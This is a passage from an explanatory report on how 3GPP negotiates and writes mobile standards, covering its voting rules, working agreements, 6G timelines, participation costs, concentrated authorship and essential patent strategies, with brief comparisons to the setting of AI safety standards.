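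That is roughly a quarter, almost eight years after 3GPP approved standalone 5G. The order of the drops probably contributed, since operators that could sell 5G on their old core had less reason to buy a new one. It can't be the whole explanation, because those operators could have upgraded at any time and most evidently did not think it worth the money. Ericsson sells core networks, so it has an interest in persuading them to upgrade.

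For 6G, 3GPP chose a single drop, so all of Release 21 has one code freeze. According to StreamingMeme's *3GPP sets March 2029 for first 6G standards code freeze* (2026), a summary of a report in the trade publication Light Reading, the reason was to avoid the problems of phased development. The choice fits a wider effort to keep 6G simple. The research company Ofinno says the radio plenary wants "lean and streamlined standards", without the many options that burdened 5G. A release issued in stages tends to add options, because each stage needs its own way of working with the older network.

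In Release 15, 3GPP could issue the parts that were ready while it argued about the rest. By choosing a single drop for Release 21, it has given up that option. It can postpone extras to Release 22, but not the essentials, because a 6G network needs a radio link, a core and security from its first day. If delegates fail to agree on something essential, they will have to delay the whole release or go back to issuing it in several drops.

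At the June 2026 meeting, the plenary approved the end date for the release but put off an essential question: how operators will move their networks from 5G to 6G. Operators had wanted an answer for more than a year. The chairman of the radio plenary, Younsun Kim of Samsung, said that "no decisions were possible" and hoped for input at the September plenary in Madrid. Vodafone had warned in a contribution that a good decision in September would require decisions affecting hardware in June.

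## How rival companies and countries reach agreement

Companies come to 3GPP with products and research behind the solutions they favour, and nobody at 3GPP can order them to accept a different one. They settle most disputes by negotiation. When negotiation fails, the rules let a large majority overrule a small minority, but they help much less when a group is evenly split.

### One proposal, from upload to approval

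Suppose a specification sets no waiting time before a phone retries a failed connection. One manufacturer's phones wait two seconds and a rival's wait five. An engineer at the first company writes a change request that would set the wait at two seconds. The working group's chair has circulated an agenda and a document deadline at least 21 days before the meeting, and the engineer uploads her request in time.

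A delegate presents her proposal for how long a phone should wait, and a rival company's delegate objects because his company has already built a five-second wait into its chips. The chair asks them to talk outside the session. They work out a version in which the network tells the phone how long to wait, between two and five seconds. She submits it as a new document with a new number, nobody objects, and the chair declares it "agreed".

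The plenary still has to confirm the engineer's change request because, as *Two ways of deciding* explains, a working group "agrees" a request but only the plenary "approves" it. If she had not won enough support, the group might have marked her request "not pursued", a phrase 3GPP adopted because some groups would no longer accept "rejected".

Groups can also decide by email between meetings. 3GPP's working methods, as reproduced by WhatTheSpec, treat silence during the comment period as agreement, so an objector has to notice the proposal and reply in time. Objecting at an in-person meeting takes more effort, because a company must have a delegate in the room to object or vote and cannot do either online.

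### What the chair can do

3GPP's definition of consensus leaves a lot to judgement. In practice, the chair usually decides whether opposition is sustained, whether the issue is substantial and whether the objectors are an important part of the interests concerned.

Under the rules published by 3GPP (2025) and last amended in January 2026, a chair who cannot find consensus may call a vote. A proposal passes if 71% of the votes cast are in favour, and abstentions do not count. The chair words each question so that a "yes" vote is a vote to act. To choose between two options, the group votes on one first and votes on the other only if the first fails. The chair picks the order, which could decide the result if most members would accept either option.

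A vote can also fail to settle a dispute. If 60% of the voters want A, 40% want B and everyone votes against the option they like less, neither option reaches the required 71%. Voting therefore settles only lopsided disputes, and close ones need further negotiation.

Chairs must act impartially. Each group elects its own chair for two years, and a chair who has served two terms can stand again only if there is no other candidate. If 30% of the members on a group's list ask for it, the group holds a secret ballot on dismissing the chair. Dismissal again needs 71%.

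A member can appeal a chair's ruling on a vote to the coordination group above the plenaries. A member that thinks a chair is biased can have its objection recorded in the minutes and then take it to the same group. The plenaries and the coordination group also hear technical appeals. The chair's ruling stands unless the coordination group overturns it, so work continues during an appeal. Members must go through these appeals before taking 3GPP or its officials to court.

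### Who may vote

A company earns the right to vote in a group by attending its meetings. It qualifies at its second in-person meeting, as long as it has not missed three in a row between the two, or at its third consecutive meeting if some are online. It loses the vote after missing three consecutive in-person meetings, or two consecutive meetings if at least one was online. Hayes, who then chaired the body that maintains these rules, writes in *Procedures for the New Age* that the principle behind them is commitment to the group.

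The pandemic made that principle hard to apply, because companies that could not travel could not earn a vote. In March 2022, 3GPP began to count online attendance toward voting rights. It also paused formal votes for each group's next two meetings to give those companies time to qualify.

Each member has one vote, but a large company can hold several memberships through its subsidiaries and through different partner bodies. Since February 2024, 3GPP has capped a corporate group at 16 votes in any ballot, with no more than eight through the same partner body. Large companies still have a good deal of influence. If 100 members voted, 30 votes against a proposal would block it, so two corporate groups casting 16 votes each could block it on their own.

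A vote at a meeting normally needs a quorum of 30% of the members on the group's voting list. A member may carry proxies for up to five others at an in-person meeting, but not all of those proxies count towards the quorum.

### Going ahead over an objection

3GPP has a procedure, which it adopted in 2009, for cases where a clear majority favours one approach and a small minority will not give way. The chair declares a "working agreement", a tentative decision in favour of the majority, and the work continues on that basis. The objectors can challenge it until seven days before the next meeting of the group or of its parent plenary, whichever comes first. (If that meeting is less than 14 days away, the one after it counts instead.)

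The agreement becomes final unless someone challenges it, in which case the members vote. If it gets less than 71% of the vote, it fails, and the group has to reverse every change based on it and resume seeking consensus.

3GPP's *TSG Working Agreements* lists 59 of these decisions between August 2011 and August 2024, leaving out one apparent duplicate:

| What happened | Number |
|---|---|
| Nobody challenged the agreement in time | 37 |
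| The objectors withdrew | 7 |
| The two sides compromised | 7 |
| Members overturned it in a vote | 5 |
| Members confirmed it in a vote | 3 |

Delegates settled some very small disputes by compromise. In 2014, those working on GSM could not agree on a figure, so they averaged all the companies' proposals, then averaged the result with the second least strict proposal. Nobody challenged it. In November 2019, twelve companies wanted to remove a procedure from Release 16 because work on its security had stalled, and two objected. The group moved the procedure to Release 17 to give delegates more time to solve the problem, and nobody challenged that decision.

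3GPP also votes on technical questions outside this procedure, but not often. Its *Elections and Technical Votes* lists 17 ballots between March 2021 and May 2025 that were not elections. 3GPP probably held fewer votes than that, because at least three of the ballots concerned working agreements that ended in a withdrawal or a compromise. Four of the 17 ballots were in 2023, when 3GPP approved 17,759 change requests. None were between February 2022 and May 2023, when it finished Release 17.

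A vote can affect how people negotiate even if it is rarely used. An objector with the support of only 10% of the members would gain a few weeks at most by holding out. Three of the challenges in 2023 and 2024 went to a vote 19, 20 and 33 days after 3GPP registered the agreement. The objector would do better to drop its objection in exchange for a small change in the text while the majority still wants the matter closed.

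The majority also has a reason to bargain, because it may lose. In five of the eight votes, support that the chair had taken for a clear majority came to less than 71%. These results make the threat of a challenge credible, although they do not show that objectors usually win, since a company that expects to lose will probably withdraw before the vote.

According to Ofinno, a working group declared an agreement in early 2026 on how much spectrum 6G devices could use in the 7 GHz band. Someone challenged it, which sent the question to the March plenary in Fukuoka. Delegates there found a way forward without a formal vote.

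The register does not prove that the threat of a vote caused these compromises. It lists only disputes in which a chair declared a working agreement, and some of the objectors might have given way without that threat. A better test would compare how long similar disputes lasted before and after 2009.

### Four days in Singapore

The plenary for services and architecture met in Singapore from 9 to 12 June 2026. According to *Why a group of groups needs a meeting of its own*, 568 people registered, 110 of them to attend online, and 365 checked in, which counts towards a company's voting rights. Attendees dealt with 346 documents containing 689 change requests to 114 specifications.

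The plenary could get through so much because the working groups had already done most of the arguing. Five working groups submitted 225 of the documents. The plenary also decides on change requests in packs, and one such decision approved 23 corrections. *A week in one room* counts 673 change requests in such packs.

The plenary approved 199 of the documents, according to *Inside one plenary*. It marked 68 "noted", meaning delegates took note of them without making a decision, and 60 "revised", meaning a new version replaced them. It postponed only five. Two ended as "merged", including one company's draft of a letter that a rival had also drafted, as *What it did, and what the record will not say* describes.

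Other decisions, such as the dates for Release 21, needed more than one group. Those dates bind the writers of both the radio specifications and the architecture, so the services plenary settled them in a joint session with the radio plenary. Microwave Journal's *First 6G RAN study approved* dates the decision to 10 June, the second day of the meeting.

The delegates also decided to call the 6G core network "6GC" or "6G CN", and asked the architecture working group to propose names for the 6G interfaces by September, especially those between the radio network and the core. The draft minutes record that "Qualcomm objected to this decision", but give neither its reasons nor a vote count.

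So the plenary went ahead although a major company disagreed. The definition of consensus allows this if the opposition is not sustained or the issue is not substantial. The minutes do not explain how the chair judged this, but a request to propose names by September left Qualcomm free to argue about the names once they were submitted. 3GPP's rules let a plenary outvote a minority with 71% of the votes, although the Singapore plenary apparently did not try to. *Why a group of groups needs a meeting of its own* therefore goes too far when it infers from the missing vote count that a plenary "cannot outvote anybody".

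The plenary approved work on a speech codec that uses AI (a codec compresses a voice for transmission). Training the codec requires recordings, and delegates were unsure of 3GPP's legal position on the data. *What happens when a few hundred engineers meet for a week* describes how they referred the legal question up to the coordination group and let the engineering begin.

None of these methods settled how operators should migrate from 5G to 6G, and the plenaries left that question open.

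### Why it can pay to hold out

In *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (2012), the economists Joseph Farrell and Timothy Simcoe explain why consensus is slow. They treat a standards committee as a war of attrition, a contest won by the side that holds out longest. Two companies each have a proposal, but the committee can adopt only one, and it cannot act until one company gives in. Both companies would prefer a standard sooner, but each would also prefer to have its own proposal adopted.

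In a simpler textbook version of the contest, the delay depends on the value of winning and the cost of waiting. Winning is worth G more to each company than losing, and each month of delay costs each company c. If a company thinks its rival will give in during the next month with probability h, holding out for that month costs c and brings an expected gain of hG. In equilibrium, quitting now and waiting another month are equally good, so hG = c and h = c/G. Since either company may give in first, the average wait is about G/(2c) months.

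If winning is worth 60 million dollars more than losing, and each month of delay costs each company 5 million, the average wait for agreement is six months. The wait doubles if the difference in value between winning and losing doubles, and halves if the monthly cost of delay doubles.

The two companies in this simple version are identical, so the delay achieves nothing. Farrell and Simcoe add private information, so that each company knows how good its own proposal is but not how good its rival's is. A company with a strong proposal gains more if it is adopted and will hold out longer, so the company with the weaker proposal tends to give up first. Consensus is slow in their model, but the delay helps select the better proposal.

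The delay can outweigh the benefit of screening. Farrell and Simcoe show that an immediate random choice is sometimes better than a war of attrition and sometimes worse. A neutral party who steps in to break a deadlock can improve on both, even without knowing which proposal is better. Reducing what the companies have at stake shortens the delay and can also encourage them to improve their proposals beforehand.

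The model assumes that the companies cannot compromise or pay each other to give way. This assumption fits the retry timer example poorly, because the engineers could allow a range of values. It fits better when a compromise would make the technology worse, as it might with the basic shape of a radio signal.

In *Standard Setting Committees* (2012), Simcoe tested the connection between commercial conflict and delay at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's standards. The IETF relies on what it calls rough consensus and refuses to vote. Participants may hum for or against a proposal so that the chair can gauge opinion without counting, and a single objector can hold up the proposal if nobody has answered the objection.

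The IETF slowed down between 1993 and 2003, as the internet became a business. Simcoe measured how commercial each committee was by the share of company participants in its discussions, which he called the "suit-to-beard ratio". He then compared proposed standards with documents that the IETF publishes without making them standards. If the IETF had simply become overloaded, both should have slowed down in the more commercial committees, but if companies were fighting over whose technology would win, the proposed standards should have slowed down most.

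Simcoe found the second pattern and linked the slowdown to conflicts over who would gain from a standard. The comparison makes overload a less likely explanation, but it does not rule out that companies were drawn to standards that were already harder to write.

### How 3GPP shortens the wait

Several features of 3GPP's process help speed up agreement, although by this reasoning 3GPP should be very slow, since its members are commercial rivals and the stakes are high.

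The fixed release date discourages delay. A company that blocks a feature past the freeze may keep its own version out of the release too, and both sides then wait for the next one. Meeting quotas add to the pressure to agree.

3GPP also reduces what a company loses by giving in. Delegates can sometimes put one solution in the current release and the other in the next. They can also sometimes include both as options, though manufacturers may then have to build and test more versions. Patent licensing lets a company that loses the argument still build products with the winning technology.

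A working agreement resembles the neutral tie-breaker in Farrell and Simcoe's model, but a chair can use it only when one side already has a clear majority. Evenly matched contests, which are probably the longest, therefore have no tie-breaker.

The same companies also meet every few months to negotiate many subjects, so a delegate who gives way on one feature can ask for support on another in return. This matters most when the plenaries choose the content of a release. Mayer, who chaired the services plenary at the time, writes in *Agreeing on the Content of 3GPP Releases* that the content of Release 18 took more than six months to negotiate. The parties included railways and carmakers as well as the telecoms industry.

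If the contest between companies screens out weaker proposals, cutting it short could let more of them through. 3GPP can partly offset this risk by asking for evidence, as it did when it required measurable gains before extending 5G's radio technology for 6G. Engineers can compare two radio signals in a simulation instead of inferring which is better from how stubbornly each company defends its own.

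A body that writes AI safety standards could fairly easily adopt the 71% vote and the working agreement. Voting rights earned by attendance would be harder to justify, because they would favour developers that can afford to send staff to every meeting over civil society groups that cannot. The threat of a vote would also encourage less compromise if the loser could ignore the result. A phone maker that loses a vote at 3GPP will normally follow the specification anyway, because its phones have to connect to the network.

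### American and Chinese companies in one process

The officials at the Singapore meeting came from companies on both sides of the rivalry between the United States and China. Puneet Jain of Intel chaired the meeting, and the vice chairs were from China Mobile, South Korea's LG Electronics and Germany's Deutsche Telekom.

3GPP's structure makes it easier for rivals to agree. American companies can join through ATIS and Chinese companies through CCSA. Each body publishes the specifications as its own, so neither country has to adopt a document issued by the other. Under 3GPP's rules, national requirements also go in as options without debate, which keeps some political disputes out of the meetings.

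In the coordination group, each of the seven partner bodies has one vote, and a proposal again needs 71%. Five of the seven votes (71.4%) are just enough, so neither the American nor the Chinese body could block a decision alone if all seven voted.

The partners have recently tightened the rules on who leads working groups. Since February 2025, no more than two of a group's three elected leaders may come from companies based in the same partner's territory. If a group has had two such leaders for four years, it may have no more than one from that territory for the next four. Neither limit applies if nobody else stands. These rules and the cap on corporate votes suggest that some members feared domination by a single company or country, although 3GPP's rulebook contains no explanation for them.

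American export controls nearly disrupted the arrangement. In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei, the Chinese equipment maker, on its Entity List, which meant American companies needed a licence to give it controlled technology. Engineers explain technology to everyone at a standards meeting, so American companies were unsure how freely their delegates could speak in front of Huawei's. Some became more cautious about taking part, and the US government began to worry that the restriction was weakening American influence over the standards.

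In June 2020 the department made an exception allowing American companies to release certain technology to Huawei without a licence if they did so to help develop a standard. In September 2022 it extended the exception to other organisations on the list and to some software. The government kept its restrictions on selling to Huawei, but it decided that sharing some technology was better than leaving the standards meetings to Huawei.

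It is uncertain whether this will last through 6G. In February 2024 the United States and nine other governments, including those of Japan, South Korea, France and the United Kingdom, endorsed principles for 6G. These governments called for global standards, but also for trusted technology that protects national security. China did not endorse the principles. If governments came to regard a rival's technology as a threat even inside a shared specification, each side might write its own specification, as rival groups in the industry did for the second and third generations.

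So far the evidence points towards a single 6G standard. All seven partner bodies committed themselves in 2023 to writing the 6G specifications in 3GPP, and the plenaries have since agreed on the dates. A split would also be expensive, because manufacturers would have to design for two systems or give up part of the world market. Even with a single standard, American and Chinese operators could buy from different suppliers, as the United States already keeps new Huawei equipment out of its networks.

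## Who does the work and what it costs

3GPP's members pay for the engineers who write its specifications because they expect to earn more from the result than it costs them. An engineer who follows one working group and its plenary may spend ten weeks a year in meetings. This amount of labour helps to explain how 3GPP finishes so many specifications at once, and why a few companies that can afford large teams write most of the text.

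### Hours in meetings

Baron and colleagues estimated the labour from the attendance lists of 825 working group meetings between 2005 and 2014. They assumed that everyone listed worked eight hours on each day of a meeting, and arrived at a total of 3,452,040 person-hours. Some delegates will have skipped sessions, but the total leaves out the network management group, which was responsible for more specifications than any other.

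Two of the paper's three authors worked at Qualcomm, which had a reason to emphasise the scale of the work. The paper argues that people who complain of "too many" patents on mobile standards overlook how much technology the standards contain. But the attendance lists are public, so anyone who distrusts the total can recalculate it.

Delegates spent 453,192 hours in meetings in 2011, the busiest year. At 1,800 working hours a year, that is equivalent to about 250 people attending meetings full time. The delegates came from 219 firms, so the average firm supplied the equivalent of slightly more than one full-time person.

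Over the ten years, the radio groups used 55% of the hours. The physical-layer group alone used 18%, more than the four core network groups together. The security group used 3%, equivalent to about six people working full time, and the group that writes conformance tests for handsets used 5%, or about nine.

Delegates also have to travel, read each other's documents and prepare their own, sometimes with simulations. The added work can be roughly estimated for 2011. At an average of 37 hours per attendance, delegates attended meetings about 12,250 times that year. If they lost one working day to travel each time, travel adds the equivalent of 54 full-time people. The groups received 41,068 documents, and if each took two days to prepare, that adds another 365. The total is then about 670 full-time people, compared with 250 for the meetings alone. Both the travel day and the two days per document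 are assumptions. The second could easily be wrong by a factor of two, because preparation may take anywhere from an hour for a letter to another group to weeks for a simulation.

The sum still leaves out the research behind the proposals. According to UKTIN's *Standards for Telecoms*, which a group of British telecoms experts wrote in 2024, delegates at some companies do the research themselves and then argue for it in the meetings, while at others they present what a separate team has invented. This makes it hard to separate the cost of research from the cost of standards. Nokia spent 4.3 billion euros on research and development in 2023, but only part of that can have been for standards.

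### What happens to the documents

Baron and colleagues also collected 301,316 documents that members and working groups submitted between 2005 and 2013, and sorted them by outcome:

| Outcome | Documents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 81,527 | 27% |
| Sent back for revision | 73,601 | 24% |
| Noted | 63,045 | 21% |
| Not treated | 44,610 | 15% |
| Rejected or withdrawn | 21,260 | 7% |
| No decision recorded | 17,273 | 6% |

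They conclude that less than a third of proposals make it into the standard. This probably understates how many ideas succeed, because the database counts a document and its revised version separately. Excluding documents sent back for revision, 36% were approved. Many of the rest were discussion papers, agendas or letters, which nobody expected to become part of a specification.

The groups rarely rejected documents outright. A document was twice as likely to go untreated, usually because the group ran out of time, as to be rejected or withdrawn. The groups received roughly 365 documents per meeting, which in a 40-hour week leaves less than seven minutes for each. More staff at the member companies would not fix this, and could make it worse by producing more documents for the same few days, so 3GPP has to ration meeting time and documents as well as recruit people.

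### The scale today

The meetings have grown since then. About 1,500 experts met in Dallas for one week in November 2025, according to 3GPP's *Highlights* (2025). At eight hours a day for five days, that is 60,000 hours, or 33 years of one person's full-time work. TelecomTV's *Running towards Rel-19 freeze* (2025) reports that more than 1,500 people went to Bengaluru that August for the five radio groups alone, while the other groups met in Sweden. That is an average of 300 per group, compared with 113 at the average working group meeting from 2005 to 2014.

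3GPP counted 27,000 registrations for 176 meetings in 2025. If everyone who registered had stayed for 37 hours, the earlier average, the total would be about a million hours, or the work of 555 full-time people. But many people who register do not attend. At the Singapore plenary in June 2026, only 64% checked in, and at that rate the estimate falls to about 360 people. The true number is uncertain but probably well above the 2011 peak.

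3GPP's 2026 calendar has six main weeks of working group meetings and four weeks of plenaries. A radio engineer who goes to all of them visits Gothenburg, Fukuoka, Malta, China, Singapore, Maastricht, Madrid, South Korea, Calgary and Boston. Ten weeks of meetings take about 400 hours, or 22% of a working year, not counting travel or preparation.

A company that joins through ETSI also pays for attendance. ETSI counts one delegate at one meeting as one attendance and charges by band (ETSI, 2025). The table below shows some of the bands. The last column is the charge divided by the largest number of attendances the band allows.

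| Attendances in a year | Charge (euros, before VAT) | Lowest cost per attendance (euros) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 900 | 300 |
| 4 to 10 | 3,000 | 300 |
| 21 to 30 | 13,480 | 449 |
| 51 to 100 | 31,460 | 315 |
| 201 to 300 | 61,420 | 205 |
| 601 to 700 | 109,350 | 156 |
| 901 to 1,000 | 221,700 | 222 |

A delegate who attended ten meetings would cost her employer 3,000 euros in these charges, which is little compared with ten weeks of salary, flights and hotels. A medium-sized company with 30 attendances pays nearly three times as much per attendance as a company with 700, although the rate rises again for the very largest delegations.

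### The support staff

3GPP also has a permanent support team, the Mobile Competence Centre (MCC), whose staff do not represent any of the competing companies. Its head is secretary of the coordination group above the plenaries, and its officers are secretaries of working groups. One officer, Patrick Merias, joined in 2007 and was secretary of the physical-layer group when he retired in August 2025. ETSI provides 3GPP's administrative and logistical support, according to UKTIN.

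These people do work that delegates would otherwise have to divide among themselves. At the end of 2025, for example, the MCC was writing the summary of Release 19 while delegates were already busy with Release 20. Because the secretaries are neutral, companies also don't have to trust a rival to keep the record of a dispute.

Each working group keeps its own records, in a format that changes every year or two. Baron and colleagues found 28,084 different entries in the column for a document's outcome and reduced them to the six in the table above.

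A body writing AI safety standards could copy 3GPP's support team more easily than most of what 3GPP does, because a support team needs only a budget.

### A few firms write most of the text

Of the 492 firms that attended meetings, nine submitted 60% of the documents and 161 submitted none. The ten most active firms in each working group wrote between 47% and 79% of its documents. Their share was lowest in the group that sets service requirements, where a company needs to know what it wants from a network but not how to build it.

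The leadership is concentrated too. A candidate for chair usually needs an employer's permission, because the job takes a lot of time. At the end of 2025, companies employed all 18 chairs of the plenaries and working groups, and Samsung employed three of them. Some of these jobs may be hard to fill. In 2025 the group for handset tests re-elected Jacob John of Motorola Mobility for a sixth term, which the rules allow only if nobody else stands.

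This concentration may be one reason for 3GPP's speed. Settling differences between every pair of the 492 firms would take 120,786 negotiations, while nine firms would need only 36. The other firms can still object, but a company that has submitted nothing on a subject usually has less to defend, and the rest may have little reason to hold out once the main contributors agree. This explanation is plausible, but Baron and colleagues did not test it by comparing how quickly the more and less concentrated groups finish their work.

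Concentration can also give established companies control over standards. UKTIN's experts believe that the largest companies set the timetable and details to suit their own customers and products, and that this creates barriers for newcomers. They write that the specifications for connections inside a network contain many options, probably because each major vendor was protecting its own capabilities. Two products can therefore follow the same standard and still work badly together, which makes it harder for an operator to mix equipment from different suppliers.

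UKTIN's view is expert opinion, and counting documents is a crude measure of influence, because a firm that submits many small corrections may shape a specification less than a firm with one good idea. Still, the example of the options suggests both readings are partly right. A few large vendors can agree quickly by letting each keep its own version, and smaller competitors and customers then bear the cost.

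In mobile standards, the customers can push back, because operators such as China Mobile and Deutsche Telekom are large, send their own engineers and chair some of the groups. Concentrated authorship would be more worrying in an AI safety standard. If a few large developers wrote most of it, they would be setting limits on their own conduct, and the people those limits should protect might have no representatives of comparable influence.

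### Small firms, academics and the public

UKTIN counted 56 British members of 3GPP in 2024. Fewer than half had their headquarters in Britain, and these included one university and at most eight small firms. ETSI's 111 British members were more varied, including 26 micro, small and medium-sized firms and eight universities. UKTIN attributes this variety to ETSI's lower barriers to taking part and wider range of subjects.

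The main barrier for small firms at 3GPP is the need to commit a specialist's time for several years, which is hard to justify when a firm is worried about this month's payroll. UKTIN notes that a small firm's standards team may be one person "or even a fraction of a person", and one person can follow perhaps one or two of the working groups. Fees are only a small part of the barrier. A small firm paid about £5,400 a year to belong to ETSI and another £3,000 for 3GPP.

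Staying away does not always hurt these firms. Many sell products that rely on the standards without needing to influence them, and UKTIN thinks following 3GPP's decisions is often enough. Others develop a technology and sell it, or the whole firm, to a larger company that can take it through the standards process.

Academics' careers depend on publishing papers, and journal editors look for new results, often a large improvement on a narrow problem. Standards groups prefer a modest improvement that applies widely and works with existing equipment. A professor who spends years getting such a change into a specification may receive little credit for it from their university.

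Joint research projects can get around this. Between 2004 and 2010, European companies and universities worked together on new radio technology in three projects called WINNER. The first two included 14 universities each. Project members that also belonged to 3GPP then brought many of the results into its specifications, including work on using several antennas at once. Academics could therefore contribute without attending the meetings, but they depended on a company to argue for their ideas. Small firms had no meaningful part in any of the three projects.

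Organisations with a public purpose do take part when they need something from the network. The International Organization for Marine Aids to Navigation, an intergovernmental body that promotes the safe movement of ships, had worked with 3GPP since 2018 and became one of its market representation partners in November 2025. It specifically wanted networks that serve ships well. A group worried about compulsive phone use, the harm that Galmar regrets, would have no comparable feature to propose and would find it harder to fit its concern into a work item.

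UKTIN recommends grants for small firms and universities, and an umbrella body that would join standards organisations on their behalf. Either could help independent researchers and civil society groups take part in AI safety standards. But judging by the costs at 3GPP, waiving fees would help little unless somebody also paid for participants' time.

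## Why companies want one mobile standard, and whether they want one for AI safety

A phone maker that ignores the mobile standard loses most of its sales, because its phones have to work with other manufacturers' base stations. Economists call this a network effect, meaning that a product gains value as more people use it or more products work with it. Network effects give 3GPP's members a reason to pay for the specifications and an even stronger reason to follow them. AI developers do not depend on each other in this way, because a model works just as well whether or not its developer runs the same safety tests as others.

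### What a single standard is worth

Phones and base stations on the same network must share a standard, but different networks can use different ones. In the 1990s, people on GSM and CDMA networks could call each other because the operators converted the calls between the two. But customers who switched from one kind of network to the other usually had to buy a new phone, and travellers' phones might not work abroad.

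Manufacturers like a single standard because it spreads the cost of design over more sales. If a company spends $500 million designing a modem chip, the design costs $5 per chip if it sells 100 million chips and 50 cents if it sells a billion. With two standards, it would have to pay for two designs or give up some customers.

Operators like a single standard because they can choose between several suppliers, which keeps prices down. CDMA suffered because operators lacked that choice. *Clubs and Standards* (Leiponen, 2005) describes how Qualcomm largely developed and controlled the technology, and could show that it used radio spectrum more efficiently than the method behind GSM. But CDMA reached the market late, and other equipment makers hesitated to depend on a company that controlled the technology to earn licence fees.

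A better technology can therefore lose. Leiponen cites a 1990 study of standards committees by Weiss and Sirbu, who found that a proposal was more likely to be adopted if large companies backed it, if its backers submitted many documents and if the buyers had market power. Technical superiority made no significant difference. This weakens the hope that long negotiations select the better proposal, although the study predates 3GPP.

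Taking part in 3GPP costs companies little compared with what the mobile industry earns. Baron and colleagues cite a Boston Consulting Group estimate that the industry's revenue was almost 3.3 trillion dollars in 2014. Work on 3GPP's meetings and documents took the equivalent of perhaps 670 full-time people in 2011. If each cost an employer 300,000 dollars a year, including travel, the total was about 200 million dollars, or less than a hundredth of one percent of the industry's 2014 revenue. Research costs extra, and much of the revenue would exist even with two or three competing standards. Still, a company can justify sending a few engineers even if it expects only a small gain from a better standard.

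### Essential patents and the promise to license them

Some members also earn royalties on patents that are essential to the standard, meaning that nobody can build a conforming product without using the patented invention. Under ETSI's definition, avoiding the patent must be technically impossible, so a patent on the cheapest way to conform is not essential if a more expensive way exists.

The owner of an essential patent could demand a very high price once manufacturers have built their products around the standard, or refuse to license its competitors at all. European companies had once relied on gentlemen's agreements to license such patents cheaply or for nothing, but those agreements broke down over GSM. According to the research Leiponen reviews, Motorola and its allies used patents to keep Japanese manufacturers largely out of the European GSM market in the early 1990s.

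Standards bodies now ask members to disclose the essential patents they know of and to promise licences on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms. 3GPP has no patent policy of its own, so each member follows the policy of the partner body through which it joined.

The FRAND promise does not set a price, so companies can disagree about what is fair and end up in court. *Standard essential patents*, a theoretical analysis of these disputes, finds that royalties can end up either above or below the fair rate. Manufacturers sometimes prefer to be sued, especially if trials are slow and cheap, because a slow trial weakens the threat of a court order stopping their sales.

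A few companies own most of the patents. Kang and Motohashi (2012), in *Determinants of Essential Intellectual Property Rights for Wireless Communications Standards*, examined 1,860 patents that companies had declared essential to 3GPP's third-generation standard. InterDigital owned 25%, Nokia 21%, Qualcomm 17% and Samsung 7%. InterDigital makes no phones and earns its money from licence fees, so royalties can pay for a company's work at 3GPP even if it sells nothing that uses the standard. *Patenting strategies and characteristics of declared inventions* (2013) found that ownership was less concentrated for 4G, mainly because new companies had entered the field.

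AI safety has no obvious equivalent. A developer that invented a better test for dangerous capabilities could try to patent it, but charging royalties would discourage others from using the test.

### Alliances outside 3GPP

Companies that want to influence the standard do much of their persuading before the meetings. Many 3GPP members also belong to smaller industry consortia that develop or promote particular technologies. Leiponen explains that a company can use these groups to build support for a proposal and settle the main trade-offs with its allies, then bring a more polished version to 3GPP.

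Her 2005 paper compared 3GPP's members at a single point in time. Companies with many connections through such groups had more influence in 3GPP, even after she allowed for their size, patents, industry and private alliances. But the comparison could not show whether the connections came before the influence, since influential companies may be invited to more groups.

Leiponen (2008), in *Competing Through Cooperation*, provides better evidence because she followed companies over time and used two events that changed their connections, a merger of consortia and the arrival of Asian firms. A company did not cause these events by writing better proposals, so the effect of its connections is easier to separate from the quality of its work. She found that taking part in consortia increased a company's contributions to new specifications, and that the connections it made there helped it get changes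 into specifications already under way.

3GPP's speed therefore depends partly on negotiations that do not appear in its calendar or attendance lists. This puts companies outside the consortia at a disadvantage, because they may first see a proposal when it is too late to reopen it. Leiponen advises policymakers to keep consortia open and their fees affordable for small firms.

Most members do not seem to be trying to shape the standard. Leiponen thinks they probably attend to learn where the technology is going. Bar and Leiponen (2014) suggest that another motive for contributing is to gain a better position in the network of companies that work together.

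### Patents filed the week before a meeting

In a study of 30,334 American patent applications from InterDigital, Nokia, Qualcomm and Samsung, Kang and Motohashi found that a patent was about three times as likely to become essential if at least one of its inventors had attended a meeting of 3GPP's physical-layer group. They matched the inventors' names with the group's attendance lists from 1999 to 2009.

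Companies may send their best inventors, so this does not prove that attendance made the difference. Delegates' patents also received more citations from later patents, a common measure of technical importance. A patent counts as "essential" here if its owner declared it essential, and delegates are well placed to know which of their patents to declare.

A later version of the analysis compared patents that the same people filed before, during and after their time as delegates. At the two manufacturers, Nokia and Samsung, a patent was more likely to become essential if the company applied for it while the inventor was attending meetings than after the inventor had stopped. This suggests that bargaining played a part, because former delegates still know how the standard works but can no longer bargain for their inventions. They may also have moved on to other subjects. Bekkers (2011) similarly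 found that the owner's involvement in the standards work predicted which patents became essential much better than technical merit did.

The timing of the applications is more suspicious. Kang and Bekkers (2013), in *Just-in-time inventions and the development of standards*, studied 77 meetings of the physical-layer group between January 1999 and February 2010, with 939 participants. They counted how often companies filed patents that they later declared essential:

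| Filing date | All patents per week | Inventor attended meetings | Colleague of a delegate | Company not at the meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the seven days before a meeting | 6.8 | 4.2 | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| During a meeting | 4.0 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| At other times | 2.6 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

Delegates filed more than three times as many of these patents per week just before a meeting as between meetings. Companies that did not attend filed most often during the meetings, perhaps because they could read the proposals online and then patent combinations of them or improvements to them.

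Companies were also more likely to declare a patent essential if it was filed just before a meeting. Kang and Bekkers studied 14,524 American patents and applications by people who had attended at least one meeting. The share declared essential was nearly 10% for those filed in the week before a meeting and about 6% for those filed between meetings.

Part of this pattern has an innocent explanation. An invention must be new to qualify for a patent, and a proposal on 3GPP's server is public, so a careful company applies for the patent before it uploads the proposal. But that would not explain why the essential patents that delegates filed in the week before a meeting received far fewer citations than those they filed between meetings. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, since a small fix may be useful to the standard without inspiring later inventors. Still, Kang and Bekkers conclude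 that many of these patents benefited only their owners.

They also report that, according to the former director of a large company's research laboratory, his staff would gather in a hotel room after a standards meeting, combine ideas that other participants had mentioned and immediately prepare patent applications. The practice was most common among companies that worked at several levels of the industry, from technology to products, and among the leaders of the previous generation.

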